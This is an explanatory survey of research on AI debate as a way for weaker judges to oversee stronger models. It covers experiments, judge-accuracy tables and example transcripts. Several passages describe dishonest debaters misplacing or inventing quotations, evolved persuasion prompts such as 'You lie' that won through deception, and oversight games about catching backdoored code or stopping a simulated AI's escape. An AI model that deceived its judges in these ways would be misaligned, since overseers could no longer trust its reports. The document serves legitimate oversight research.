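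In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues examined whether models argue worse for a side they reject. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, asked each model for its view five times, and then reworded the questions. They kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated one another over three rounds, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

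Debaters won more often when they defended the side they believed in, possibly because the judge already shared their opinions. But when another model compared two arguments by the same debater on the same question, it rated the argument against the debater's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. This suggests that these models could write a good case for a position they had rejected, which earlier models had struggled to do. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study could not test how well the models would defend a factual claim they knew to be false.

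The same study compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with ones in which they took turns. When they took turns, the second debater had a significant advantage, as in the digit game. This might mean that the models rebutted effectively, or only that having the last word swayed the judge.

Repetition is still a concern in longer debates. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debate 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship. The models debated every motion in six languages, with eight turns per debate. A program split each turn into claims and measured how similar each claim was to the closest earlier one.

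Similarity rose during a debate because there were more earlier claims to match. The models may have been repeating themselves, but a good rebuttal also has to return to the claim it attacks, and the measure cannot distinguish the two. Some evidence suggests that repetition played a part. An independent model gave somewhat lower ratings to debates with higher similarity, and similarity fell when the models were told to say something new in each turn. Lai's debates are evidence that current models can fill eight turns with arguments, but they don't show how many of those arguments were effective replies.

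There is even less evidence on whether models know when to concede, because the rules usually forbid it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4's instructions allowed it to concede a minor point but never its answer. Carro and colleagues (2026) likewise told debaters not to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Experiments with assigned answers need such a rule, since a dishonest debater who conceded would reveal the answer to the judge. But in the original proposal, debaters were expected to recognize when nothing more they could say would change the judge's mind, and experiments that forbid conceding cannot show whether models have this ability.

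### No known threshold

The abilities did not all appear at once. By 2022, large models could write useful critiques, and in 2023 Claude 2 could produce single arguments that helped a judge. GPT-4 could keep arguing for several rounds but rarely engaged with its opponent, and in 2024 researchers still had trouble getting models to defend wrong answers about code. Full debates therefore had to wait for capable models, but this was less true of experiments that needed only some parts of a debate. Capable debaters were also not sufficient, since the freelancers in the 2022 studies argued competently and still did not help their judges.

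Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used a mathematical model in which skill at a game stays flat below some minimum level of general ability, then rises steadily, and finally levels off. They first tested the model by having language models write programs to play a counting game, in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. The results roughly followed the expected pattern, with skill flat among the weakest models and again among those that had found the best strategy.

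Engels and colleagues compared 13 models at debate, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to a version of GPT-4o. Models with more general ability were better judges on three of the four sets of questions, but as debaters they were no better than weaker models at getting a judge to choose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues expected this because, if both debaters improve together, the dishonest one lies better but the honest one also refutes better, so the judge may be wrong just as often as before. Two incompetent debaters could produce the same error rate as two excellent ones, so this result does not show whether the weakest models could debate at all.

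To find a threshold, researchers would have to vary the ability of one debater while keeping the opponent, the judge and the questions the same. They would need to do this separately for the honest and dishonest sides, because a model may be able to defend the truth long before it can defend a lie. They would also need questions that even the weakest debater could answer, or they might mistake a lack of knowledge for an inability to debate.

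## Language models debating before judges who cannot read the text

When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 debate in 2023, it rarely engaged with its opponent. Within months, Khan and colleagues got much better debates from GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, by refining its instructions and selecting the best of many drafts. Human and language model judges were both more accurate with these debates than with a single adviser, and their accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

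### One debate, round by round

The study used the hidden-text design with science fiction stories from QuALITY. The researchers kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and most hurried readers had got wrong. Both debaters were copies of the same model, and their instructions differed only in which answer to defend. The instructions did not reveal which answer was correct, because a model that knew it was defending a wrong answer would have been more likely to give up.

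Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the debaters wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's new argument until both had finished. Their instructions were to present a case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer the opponent's criticism in the third. Without these instructions, they often repeated themselves. They could make private notes before writing an argument of up to 150 words.

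As in Anthropic's experiment with Claude 2, a program labeled every marked quotation as verified or unverified. It ignored punctuation and capitalization but otherwise required an exact match. With its original instructions, a model judge trusted both kinds equally. The researchers found this by relabeling one side's genuine quotations as unverified in finished debates, which did not change the judge's accuracy. After they rewrote the instructions, accuracy fell when they relabeled the honest side's quotations and rose when they relabeled the dishonest side's.

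One question is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbor and goes hiking with him. In the correct answer, they search for uranium, find none and have lunch, while in the wrong one Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the hike.

The honest debater opened by quoting Eddie's remark that there must be uranium nearby. The dishonest debater quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive, and claimed he said it on the hike. In the second round, the honest debater replied that Eddie gave the explanation later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. By the third round, the dishonest debater had stopped defending its answer and was arguing that Teena kept learning throughout the story. The human judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

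The quotation checker could not have caught this lie, because Eddie does give the explanation. Only an opponent who had read the story could point out when he gives it.

### More persuasive debaters without training

The researchers made debaters more persuasive in two ways, without changing the model itself. The first was best-of-N, which Anthropic had also used. A debater wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, GPT-4 Turbo scored them without access to the story, and the debater used the highest-scoring version.

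The second method was critique and refinement. The debater wrote a draft, and another model that could read the story wrote several critiques, for example pointing out a repeated quotation or suggesting a better one. A scoring model picked the most helpful critique, and the debater used it to rewrite the draft. This worked less well than the first method. A GPT-4 Turbo debater that chose the best of four arguments won 57% of its debates against one that used the best of 16 critiques. The critiques also made debaters more likely to concede, because a dishonest debater sometimes received criticism it could not answer.

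To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, which combined four models with different amounts of best-of-N and critique. Each debater played four opponents over 291 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In every match, both debaters defended each answer once, so neither could benefit from getting the easier side. The researchers then looked for the Elo ratings that best fitted the observed win rates, using the formula

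predicted win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two ratings. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set the rating of plain Claude 2.1 to zero. Averaged over three judge models, GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 had −60. This difference of 201 points predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would win 76% of their debates.

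Researchers can calculate these ratings without knowing the correct answers. A debater earns a high rating by persuading the judge of both right and wrong answers, so a higher rating does not by itself mean that the judge chooses the right answer more often.

### How often the judges were right

The main comparison used 47 questions. To find human judges, the researchers hired 30 people and trained them for a week on easier questions, revealing the correct answer after each one. The researchers then kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with the others' and who explained their decisions well. They did not select judges by accuracy on the hard questions, because real supervisors would not have the answers needed to do so. After training, the judges never learned whether they had been right. They gave 953 verdicts in the final test.

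| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

All debaters and consultants in the table were GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge read up to 900 words in either format. Debate's advantage over consultancy for human judges was statistically significant both when the judges could ask questions (p = 0.048) and when they could not (p = 0.001).

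The figure for unaided people is less directly comparable because it comes from 480 answers to 24 other questions. Differences in question difficulty could therefore explain part of the 28-point gap from debate. The comparison between debate and consultancy does not have this problem. In earlier rounds of testing, with other questions and versions of the debaters, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in debates where judges asked no questions, and debate always did better than consultancy.

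The model judge's results also held on a larger set of 400 questions, where debate closed about 60% of the gap between an unaided judge and one who could read the story.

Fleming found a similar pattern in a small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, which ran the published code on 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and no best-of-N. The judge was right 40% of the time unaided, 82.5% after a debate and 85% when it could read the story. In consultancy, it was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer but only 32.5% when the consultant defended the wrong one. These average to 65%, although the post gives 57.5% because of an arithmetic error. Each question changes accuracy by 2.5 points, so the replication confirms the large benefit of debate but can't show whether best-of-N matters.

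People's confidence also helped indicate which of their verdicts in debates were correct. In debates without judge questions, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of these were correct. People tended to be underconfident, while model judges were overconfident.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human verdicts. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In a quarter of them, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. The main problem in consultancy was that the judge could not get the dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which happened in 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies.

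### Why persuasion helped in debate

The researchers calculated two ratings for each debater in the tournament, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending correct answers, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings.

This growing lead matters because judges become more accurate only if better arguments help the honest side more than the dishonest one. With the GPT-4 Turbo judge, the honest copy won 76% of debates, which corresponds to a lead of about 200 Elo points. The dishonest copy still won the other 24%, and 12% of debates with human judges.

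To test this directly, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge's accuracy rose with the debater's rating, and the correlation was strong. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 also judged more accurately when the debaters were stronger, even though best-of-N sampling had selected arguments to persuade GPT-4 Turbo. This makes it less likely that the debaters were only exploiting GPT-4 Turbo's quirks.

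In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers, so best-of-N mainly improved their arguments for wrong ones.

In a 2024 talk, Michael pointed out a weakness in this comparison, which was that the model judge believed consultants about 90% of the time. Suppose the judge believes an honest consultant with probability *h* and a dishonest one with probability *d*. Each kind of consultant appears half of the time, so

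consultant's win rate = (*h* + *d*) / 2

judge's accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *d*) / 2

If the win rate is 90%, then *h* and *d* add up to 1.8. Since *h* can't be more than 1, *d* must be at least 0.8, and the judge's accuracy can't exceed 60%. At a win rate of 100%, accuracy is exactly 50%. A very persuasive consultant therefore has to lower the accuracy of a credulous judge, whatever the quality of its arguments. Debate has no such limit, because one debater can win only if the other loses. Michael and others later repeated the comparison with a judge trained to be calibrated, and debate was still the only method in which more skilled models made the judge significantly more accurate.

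*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found evidence of this weakness of consultancy outside fiction, using model judges to evaluate claims about Covid and climate change. Consultants who defended wrong answers sharply reduced the judges' accuracy. Debate was more robust, though the results still depended on the order of speakers and the strength of the models.

### How far the trend can be trusted

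The models' reluctance to lie may explain part of the honest side's advantage, since dishonest debaters sometimes conceded. But concessions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Best-of-N should have made them less common, because a draft that concedes is unlikely to get the highest score, yet the honest side's lead grew as N increased. The models had still been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and the researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

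The trend is less certain for human judges. In a separate experiment with 32 questions and 519 verdicts, people judged debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16. They were less accurate than judges in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, which fits the trend, but the questions were different. They were also about equally accurate with both debaters, although model judges had rated Claude 139 points higher, so people and models seem to be persuaded by somewhat different things.

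In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with the Qwen 2.5 models and improved debaters in another way. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as logic, flattery and deception. The deceptive ones included "You invent data" and "You lie." Over 20 generations, debaters using the instructions competed on QuALITY questions, and a model wrote variations on the winning instructions.

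For the smallest model, Elo rating and judge accuracy had a correlation of 0.89. But this figure comes from only 10 questions, and the debaters included a deliberately inept family, which the researchers kept bad by removing its best performers. A wide range of debaters, from hopeless to competent, makes a strong correlation easier to get, so the result is weaker evidence of what happens when good debaters get better.

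In an example run, the logical strategies led for most generations, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only goal, since it can reward deception. They also evolved pairs of instructions that worked together to lead the judge to the correct answer. These pairs often scored higher than the instructions selected for persuasion on the questions used for selection, but often did the same or worse on new questions.

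### What the quotations contributed

Verified quotations account for much of the benefit. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best with quotations alone, and that GPT-4 Turbo was least accurate as a judge when debates had no quotations, because a dishonest debater could invent events and the judge had no way to check. Of the 21 human judges, 16 completed a survey, and 81% of those said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

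Quotations may also partly explain why judges did better when debaters were more persuasive. Weaker debaters more often made quotations up, while stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, so their judges saw more of the real story. The researchers limited the length of each argument but not how much of it could be quotation, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from better reasoning.

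Besides access to genuine text, the judge needed someone with a reason to quote the passages that the dishonest side left out. Consultants had the same checker and the same total number of words, but GPT-4 Turbo was right only 54% of the time after hearing from them.

One failed debate was about what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, he talks with another visitor to Earth. Paul is looking for a source of meat, and the other visitor is scouting locations for tourists who enjoy watching wars, but the lines where they say this do not name the speaker.

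The honest debater quoted the line about meat and the dishonest debater quoted the line about tourists, each saying that its line was Paul's. Both quotations were genuine. For two more rounds, each accused the other of confusing the speakers and repeated its own quotation. The judge noticed that neither quotation included anything like "said Paul," and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

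The next lines of the story could have settled the dispute. After the remark about tourists, Paul frowns and says that this could spoil a lot of good meat, so he is responding to someone else's plan. The honest debater had read these lines and had room to quote them, but it failed to find the right evidence, as honest human debaters did in many of the debates they lost in the earlier study at New York University. More skilled debaters might avoid this mistake, but the checker can't prevent it because it confirms only that words appear in the story, not who says them.

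A judge who already knew the story could answer without the debaters. Model judges may have seen the stories in training, but GPT-4 Turbo's unaided accuracy of 48% suggests that it could not recall the answers from the question alone. That result is weaker evidence about whether quotations in a debate could prompt it to recall the story. The risk is small for human judges, because most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s and the researchers never used a story twice with the same judges.

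### Can hidden text stand in for superior ability?

The main objection to these results is that the judge lacked only information that quotations could supply. When GPT-4 Turbo judged debates between copies of itself, it could follow any argument the debaters could make and was missing only the story. If a judge can't understand a step in a proof, a debater can quote the step and a program can confirm that the quotation is accurate, but the judge still won't know whether the step is valid. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments were difficult for this reason, since all of their steps were visible.

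The study contains some evidence that a judge's ability matters even when the text is hidden. When weaker models judged the same GPT-4 Turbo debaters, debate had a smaller advantage over the other methods. GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell significantly after the second round, perhaps because more argument made the decision harder. In early trials with no hidden text, arguments by GPT-4 did not help the weaker Claude 2 answer standard exam questions.

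Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only a gap in information between debaters and judge, but defend it as the most practical test for the models of the time. Weaker models weighed arguments so poorly that experiments with them gave confusing results, and hiding the story let the researchers use their best model as the judge. Some real supervision problems are similar, such as when a manager could understand a set of documents but has no time to read them.

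Stories are a favorable case for debate, even among settings where the debaters know things the judge doesn't. Each question can be answered from a single text of about 7,000 tokens, which both debaters have read. A dispute about a scientific claim might instead depend on hundreds of publications that disagree. A model may also know something from its training without being able to cite a source for it. The researchers expect debate in these cases to need some other kind of checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics or a simulator in mathematics.

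In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text or a quotation checker. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Debate can therefore help people who have no verified quotations, although these judges' final accuracy was far below the 88% in the story experiment. The researchers chose topics that few people would know about, so the judges still lacked information as well as expertise. Five leading models also judged the debates. They were already right about 85% of the time or more beforehand, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly.

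## Language models debating before judges who reason less well

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, no debater can win by revealing a decisive passage. In an example from Kenton and colleagues (2024), Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the question is how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The two possible answers are short computer programs. If one debater says that a program doesn't convert minutes into hours, quoting the program doesn't help the judge decide, because the judge already has it. The judge must follow the calculation (15 blocks of 20 minutes, or five hours) and work out which program gets that result.

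Debate should help most with judges of middling skill at arithmetic, who would miss an error alone but can recognize it once someone points it out. A judge who is good at arithmetic doesn't need the debaters, and one who is very bad at it can't tell which of them is right.

### Nine sets of questions and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. Three sets used the hidden-text design, and in the other six the judge had the same material as the debaters.

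| Set | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanations | Very hard science questions | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | The same kind of questions, without explanations | Nothing |
| MMLU | High school and college exams in many subjects | Nothing |
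| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics, with programs as answers | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logic exercises with made-up facts | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

In most sets, the researchers kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. For the logic exercises, they made the wrong answer by swapping "is" with "is not" in a correct chain of reasoning.

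Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played all the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small Google model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so three of the four were weaker than the debaters. Debates had three rounds. Both sides wrote at the same time, and each debater used the most persuasive of four drafts. Only consultants had to answer questions from the judge.

A judge's questions could help even when there was no text to quote. One consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named a program from the 1990s but no opponent, and after two evasive replies the judge chose the other answer, 2016.

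### Debate compared with no help

Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on every type of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, so comparing debate with an unaided judge is more informative.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, text hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden (text-only questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
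| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, and its accuracy on the image questions after a debate did not differ significantly from its unaided accuracy (p = 0.11).

The hidden-text results extend Khan and colleagues' finding to other texts and models. But every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the text.

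When nothing is hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant judges. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and so was no less able than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. Even the small benefit is uncertain, because it rests on one result, among several comparisons, that was just below the usual significance threshold. Carro and colleagues describe their 2026 results as consistent with these mixed findings.

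A debate can also mislead a judge who would have been right alone, because one debater always argues for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest the results were also weak because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates. They expect some training in judging might help.

Changes to the debate format made little difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and it did not matter whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or took turns. Using the best of four drafts did not clearly help either. Asking judges to reason in writing before deciding had no effect or made them less accurate, possibly because weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

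The debaters' persuasiveness also had less effect on judge accuracy than in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters on their opening arguments alone, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. When the text was hidden from the judge, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. When nothing was hidden, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less from debater to debater. All five were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill.

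### Correct objections that the judge missed

To see why debates failed when nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had chosen the wrong answer.

Twelve of the failures were on logic exercises, and in 11 of these the judge itself made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not act on it. The remaining failure was due to poor debating by the honest side.

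In the story debates, the usual problem was that the honest debater chose quotations poorly. In the logic debates, the honest debater had often refuted its opponent, as the theory requires, but the debate still failed because the judge could not follow a short deduction.

The other 12 transcripts were about common misconceptions, and their failures had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two others the dishonest debater drew the judge's attention to only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and in the last, the dispute could not be settled without an outside source.

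### Letting the adviser choose a side

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, Fabien Roger's format in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. They introduced a matching format called open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and its opponent must defend the other answer.

For this, the researchers selected existing debates and consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

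In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about equally well whether its choice was right or wrong, so they accepted most of its mistakes. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting the protagonist's wrong choices, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct ones.

Overall, open debate was not more accurate. On the hidden-text questions, judges did better with open consultancy. On the others, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy. The reason is partly arithmetic. If the adviser is right with probability *a*, then

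judge's accuracy = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

where *h* is the chance that the judge accepts a correct choice and *r* is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. When the adviser is right 84% of the time, losing one point of *h* cancels out a gain of about five points in *r*. Debate can therefore catch many more mistakes and still leave the judge less accurate overall.

Which format is better depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants an answer from a mostly reliable model may do better to trust it. A developer who uses the judge's verdicts as rewards has more reason to worry about mistakes the judge accepts, because each one trains the model to repeat an error. Kenton and colleagues see protection against such mistakes as the clearest advantage of open debate.

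The wrong choices in this comparison were the model's honest mistakes, so they don't show how judges would respond to deliberate lies. The questions the model got wrong were probably also harder than average, which would make its mistakes harder for a judge to notice.

### A critic who is free to agree

Open debate still forces the opponent to attack the protagonist's answer, even when that answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose which side to argue. Elasky and colleagues did this in May 2026 with newer models. In their format, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree. The judge, a weaker model that can see the problem and the solution, labels the solution correct or incorrect.

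The researchers chose two sets of tasks that a program could grade. One was 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ collection, where a solution must pass hidden tests. The other was the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver sees examples of how one colored grid turns into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid.

They compared debate with open consultancy and with a judge who saw only the proposed solution. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. For each label,

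F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of solutions that the judge rightly gave that label, *FP* the number that it wrongly gave the label, and *FN* the number that should have had the label but did not get it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 74% of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 43 out of 100, because it never catches a mistake.

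The gains in the table are in points of macro-F1. The last column compares a judge who saw the critic's first statement with one who saw only the solution.

| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain of debate over consultancy | Gain from the critic's first statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 | 17.7 |
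| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 2.3 |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. The researchers estimate that they would have detected a gain of about three to five points for the pairings in the last two rows.

With the larger Qwen models, the critic helped mostly by exposing mistakes. After the judge read the critic's first statement, its approval of wrong solutions fell by 35 percentage points, while its approval of correct ones barely changed. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, had rejected too many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve, and the critic's statement raised its approval of correct solutions by 33 points.

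A second consultant was not an adequate substitute for the critic. When the researchers gave each judge two independent consultants on the programming problems, each defending its own solution, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score did not improve significantly and the Qwen3-4B judge's score fell by 5.6 points.

### Why the critic helped some judges

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says.

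The larger solver was not always the better critic. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse at spotting wrong solutions than the judge alone, and in the weaker Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. In the other three pairings, the critic was clearly better, and judges that read its arguments scored within three points of it.

The researchers also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing a program. Judges in the three successful pairings had usually done so in every format. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of the sampled consultancies but only 31% of the debates. A second speaker made this judge less careful, and it tended to summarize what the two sides had said instead of testing it.

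These conditions are a hypothesis, because the experiment tested only five pairings. Both conditions failed to hold in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. They may just reflect how capable the models are.

A critic could make the checking easier by pointing to something specific, such as an input that makes a program produce the wrong output or an example grid that a puzzle's proposed rule gets wrong. This gives the judge one small fact to check, somewhat as a verified quotation or the last step of the prime-counting game does. Disputes about an essay or a research plan may not be settled by such an easy check, and Elasky and colleagues did not test whether their results extend to that kind of work.

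Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only that statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate on 94% to 99% of the questions. In the 2024 study, one round also worked as well as three. When the judge can see everything, the evidence so far supports getting a critique more than holding a long exchange. These models weren't trained to debate, though, and trained ones might make better use of later rounds.

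### How large the gain is

The 14-point gain on the programming problems depended partly on the instructions and on how weak the judge was. The researchers tried simpler instructions and a stronger judge on the same debates, with these scores out of 100:

| Judge | Instructions | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
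| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and work through an example. This seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct programs, sometimes because it invented counterexamples and miscalculated them. With simpler instructions, its scores without a critic rose by about eight points, and debate's advantage over consultancy fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this smaller advantage as the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

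With a critic, the score stayed between 83 and 85 regardless of the judge or the instructions. The advantage of having a critic shrank because judges without one improved. A critic can therefore make up for a weak judge, but the judge did not end up much better than the critic.

### Whether this changes the 2024 picture

The 2026 study shows that debate can clearly help a judge who has the same material as the debaters, which the 2024 study could not establish. It also suggests that debate may have added little in 2024 because the debaters were not much better than the judge at finding errors, or because the judge did not check their objections. The logic transcripts fit the second explanation.

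The judge's task also differed between the two studies. In 2024, the judge chose between two given answers, and one debater had to defend the wrong one. In 2026, the judge evaluated a single solution, and the critic did not have to attack it if it was correct. This difference could explain why a judge as strong as the debaters did worse after a debate in 2024 but gained a few points in 2026. The models and tasks had changed too, and Elasky and colleagues do not try to fully reconcile the results.

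The later study is less informative about deception. Its proposers and critics argued for their actual assessments, so the judge had to handle mistakes but not lies. A dishonest critic could help a wrong solution pass by agreeing with it. Judges in the successful pairings ended up about as accurate as their critics, so a dishonest critic might mislead them as effectively as an honest one helped them.

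### How wide a gap debate can bridge

Both studies paired a few stronger models with a few weaker ones. Engels and colleagues instead tried to calculate how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap means people are expected to prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time.

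The researchers assumed that people could supervise through a chain of models. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its overall chance of success is the product

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the chance that one step succeeds. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates another chance to fail. Two steps that each succeed 70% of the time give an overall chance of 49%.

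For a total gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

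The estimate for debate is far higher than those for the other games, but only 1.7 points above chance. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks an answer at random succeeds half of the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

It is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the debates were 274 points apart and the researchers never observed a gap of 400. They used 20 questions from each of four sets, and when a question came with a text, they hid it from the judge. The study therefore does not show that debate can bridge a large gap in ability.

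### Advisers who may change their minds

If a weak judge can't follow a dispute, another option is to have the models settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models that had independently given different answers. In each of up to five turns, the models looked for the crux, the specific point that explained their disagreement. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The judge read the exchange and gave a final answer.

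The researchers used 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA and two other expert-level collections, and kept only questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the debate condition, the advisers had to keep defending their original answers.

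| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Cooperation | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

The large improvement over no help is partly due to how the questions were selected. One of the two advisers was always right, so picking one at random would score 50%. Judges of debates did no better than that, and worse than judges who read two separate arguments with no rebuttals. This is stronger evidence against debate for very weak judges than the 2024 results were.

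Judges were right more often with cooperation, though mainly with the second pair of advisers. A judge who always trusted the stronger adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than judges were with cooperation.

The judge also had little influence on the result. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both advisers chose the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught it. This explains why cooperation lost its advantage with more capable judges, which could use the information that a dispute brought out. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, cooperation was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judges but about three points behind for stronger ones.

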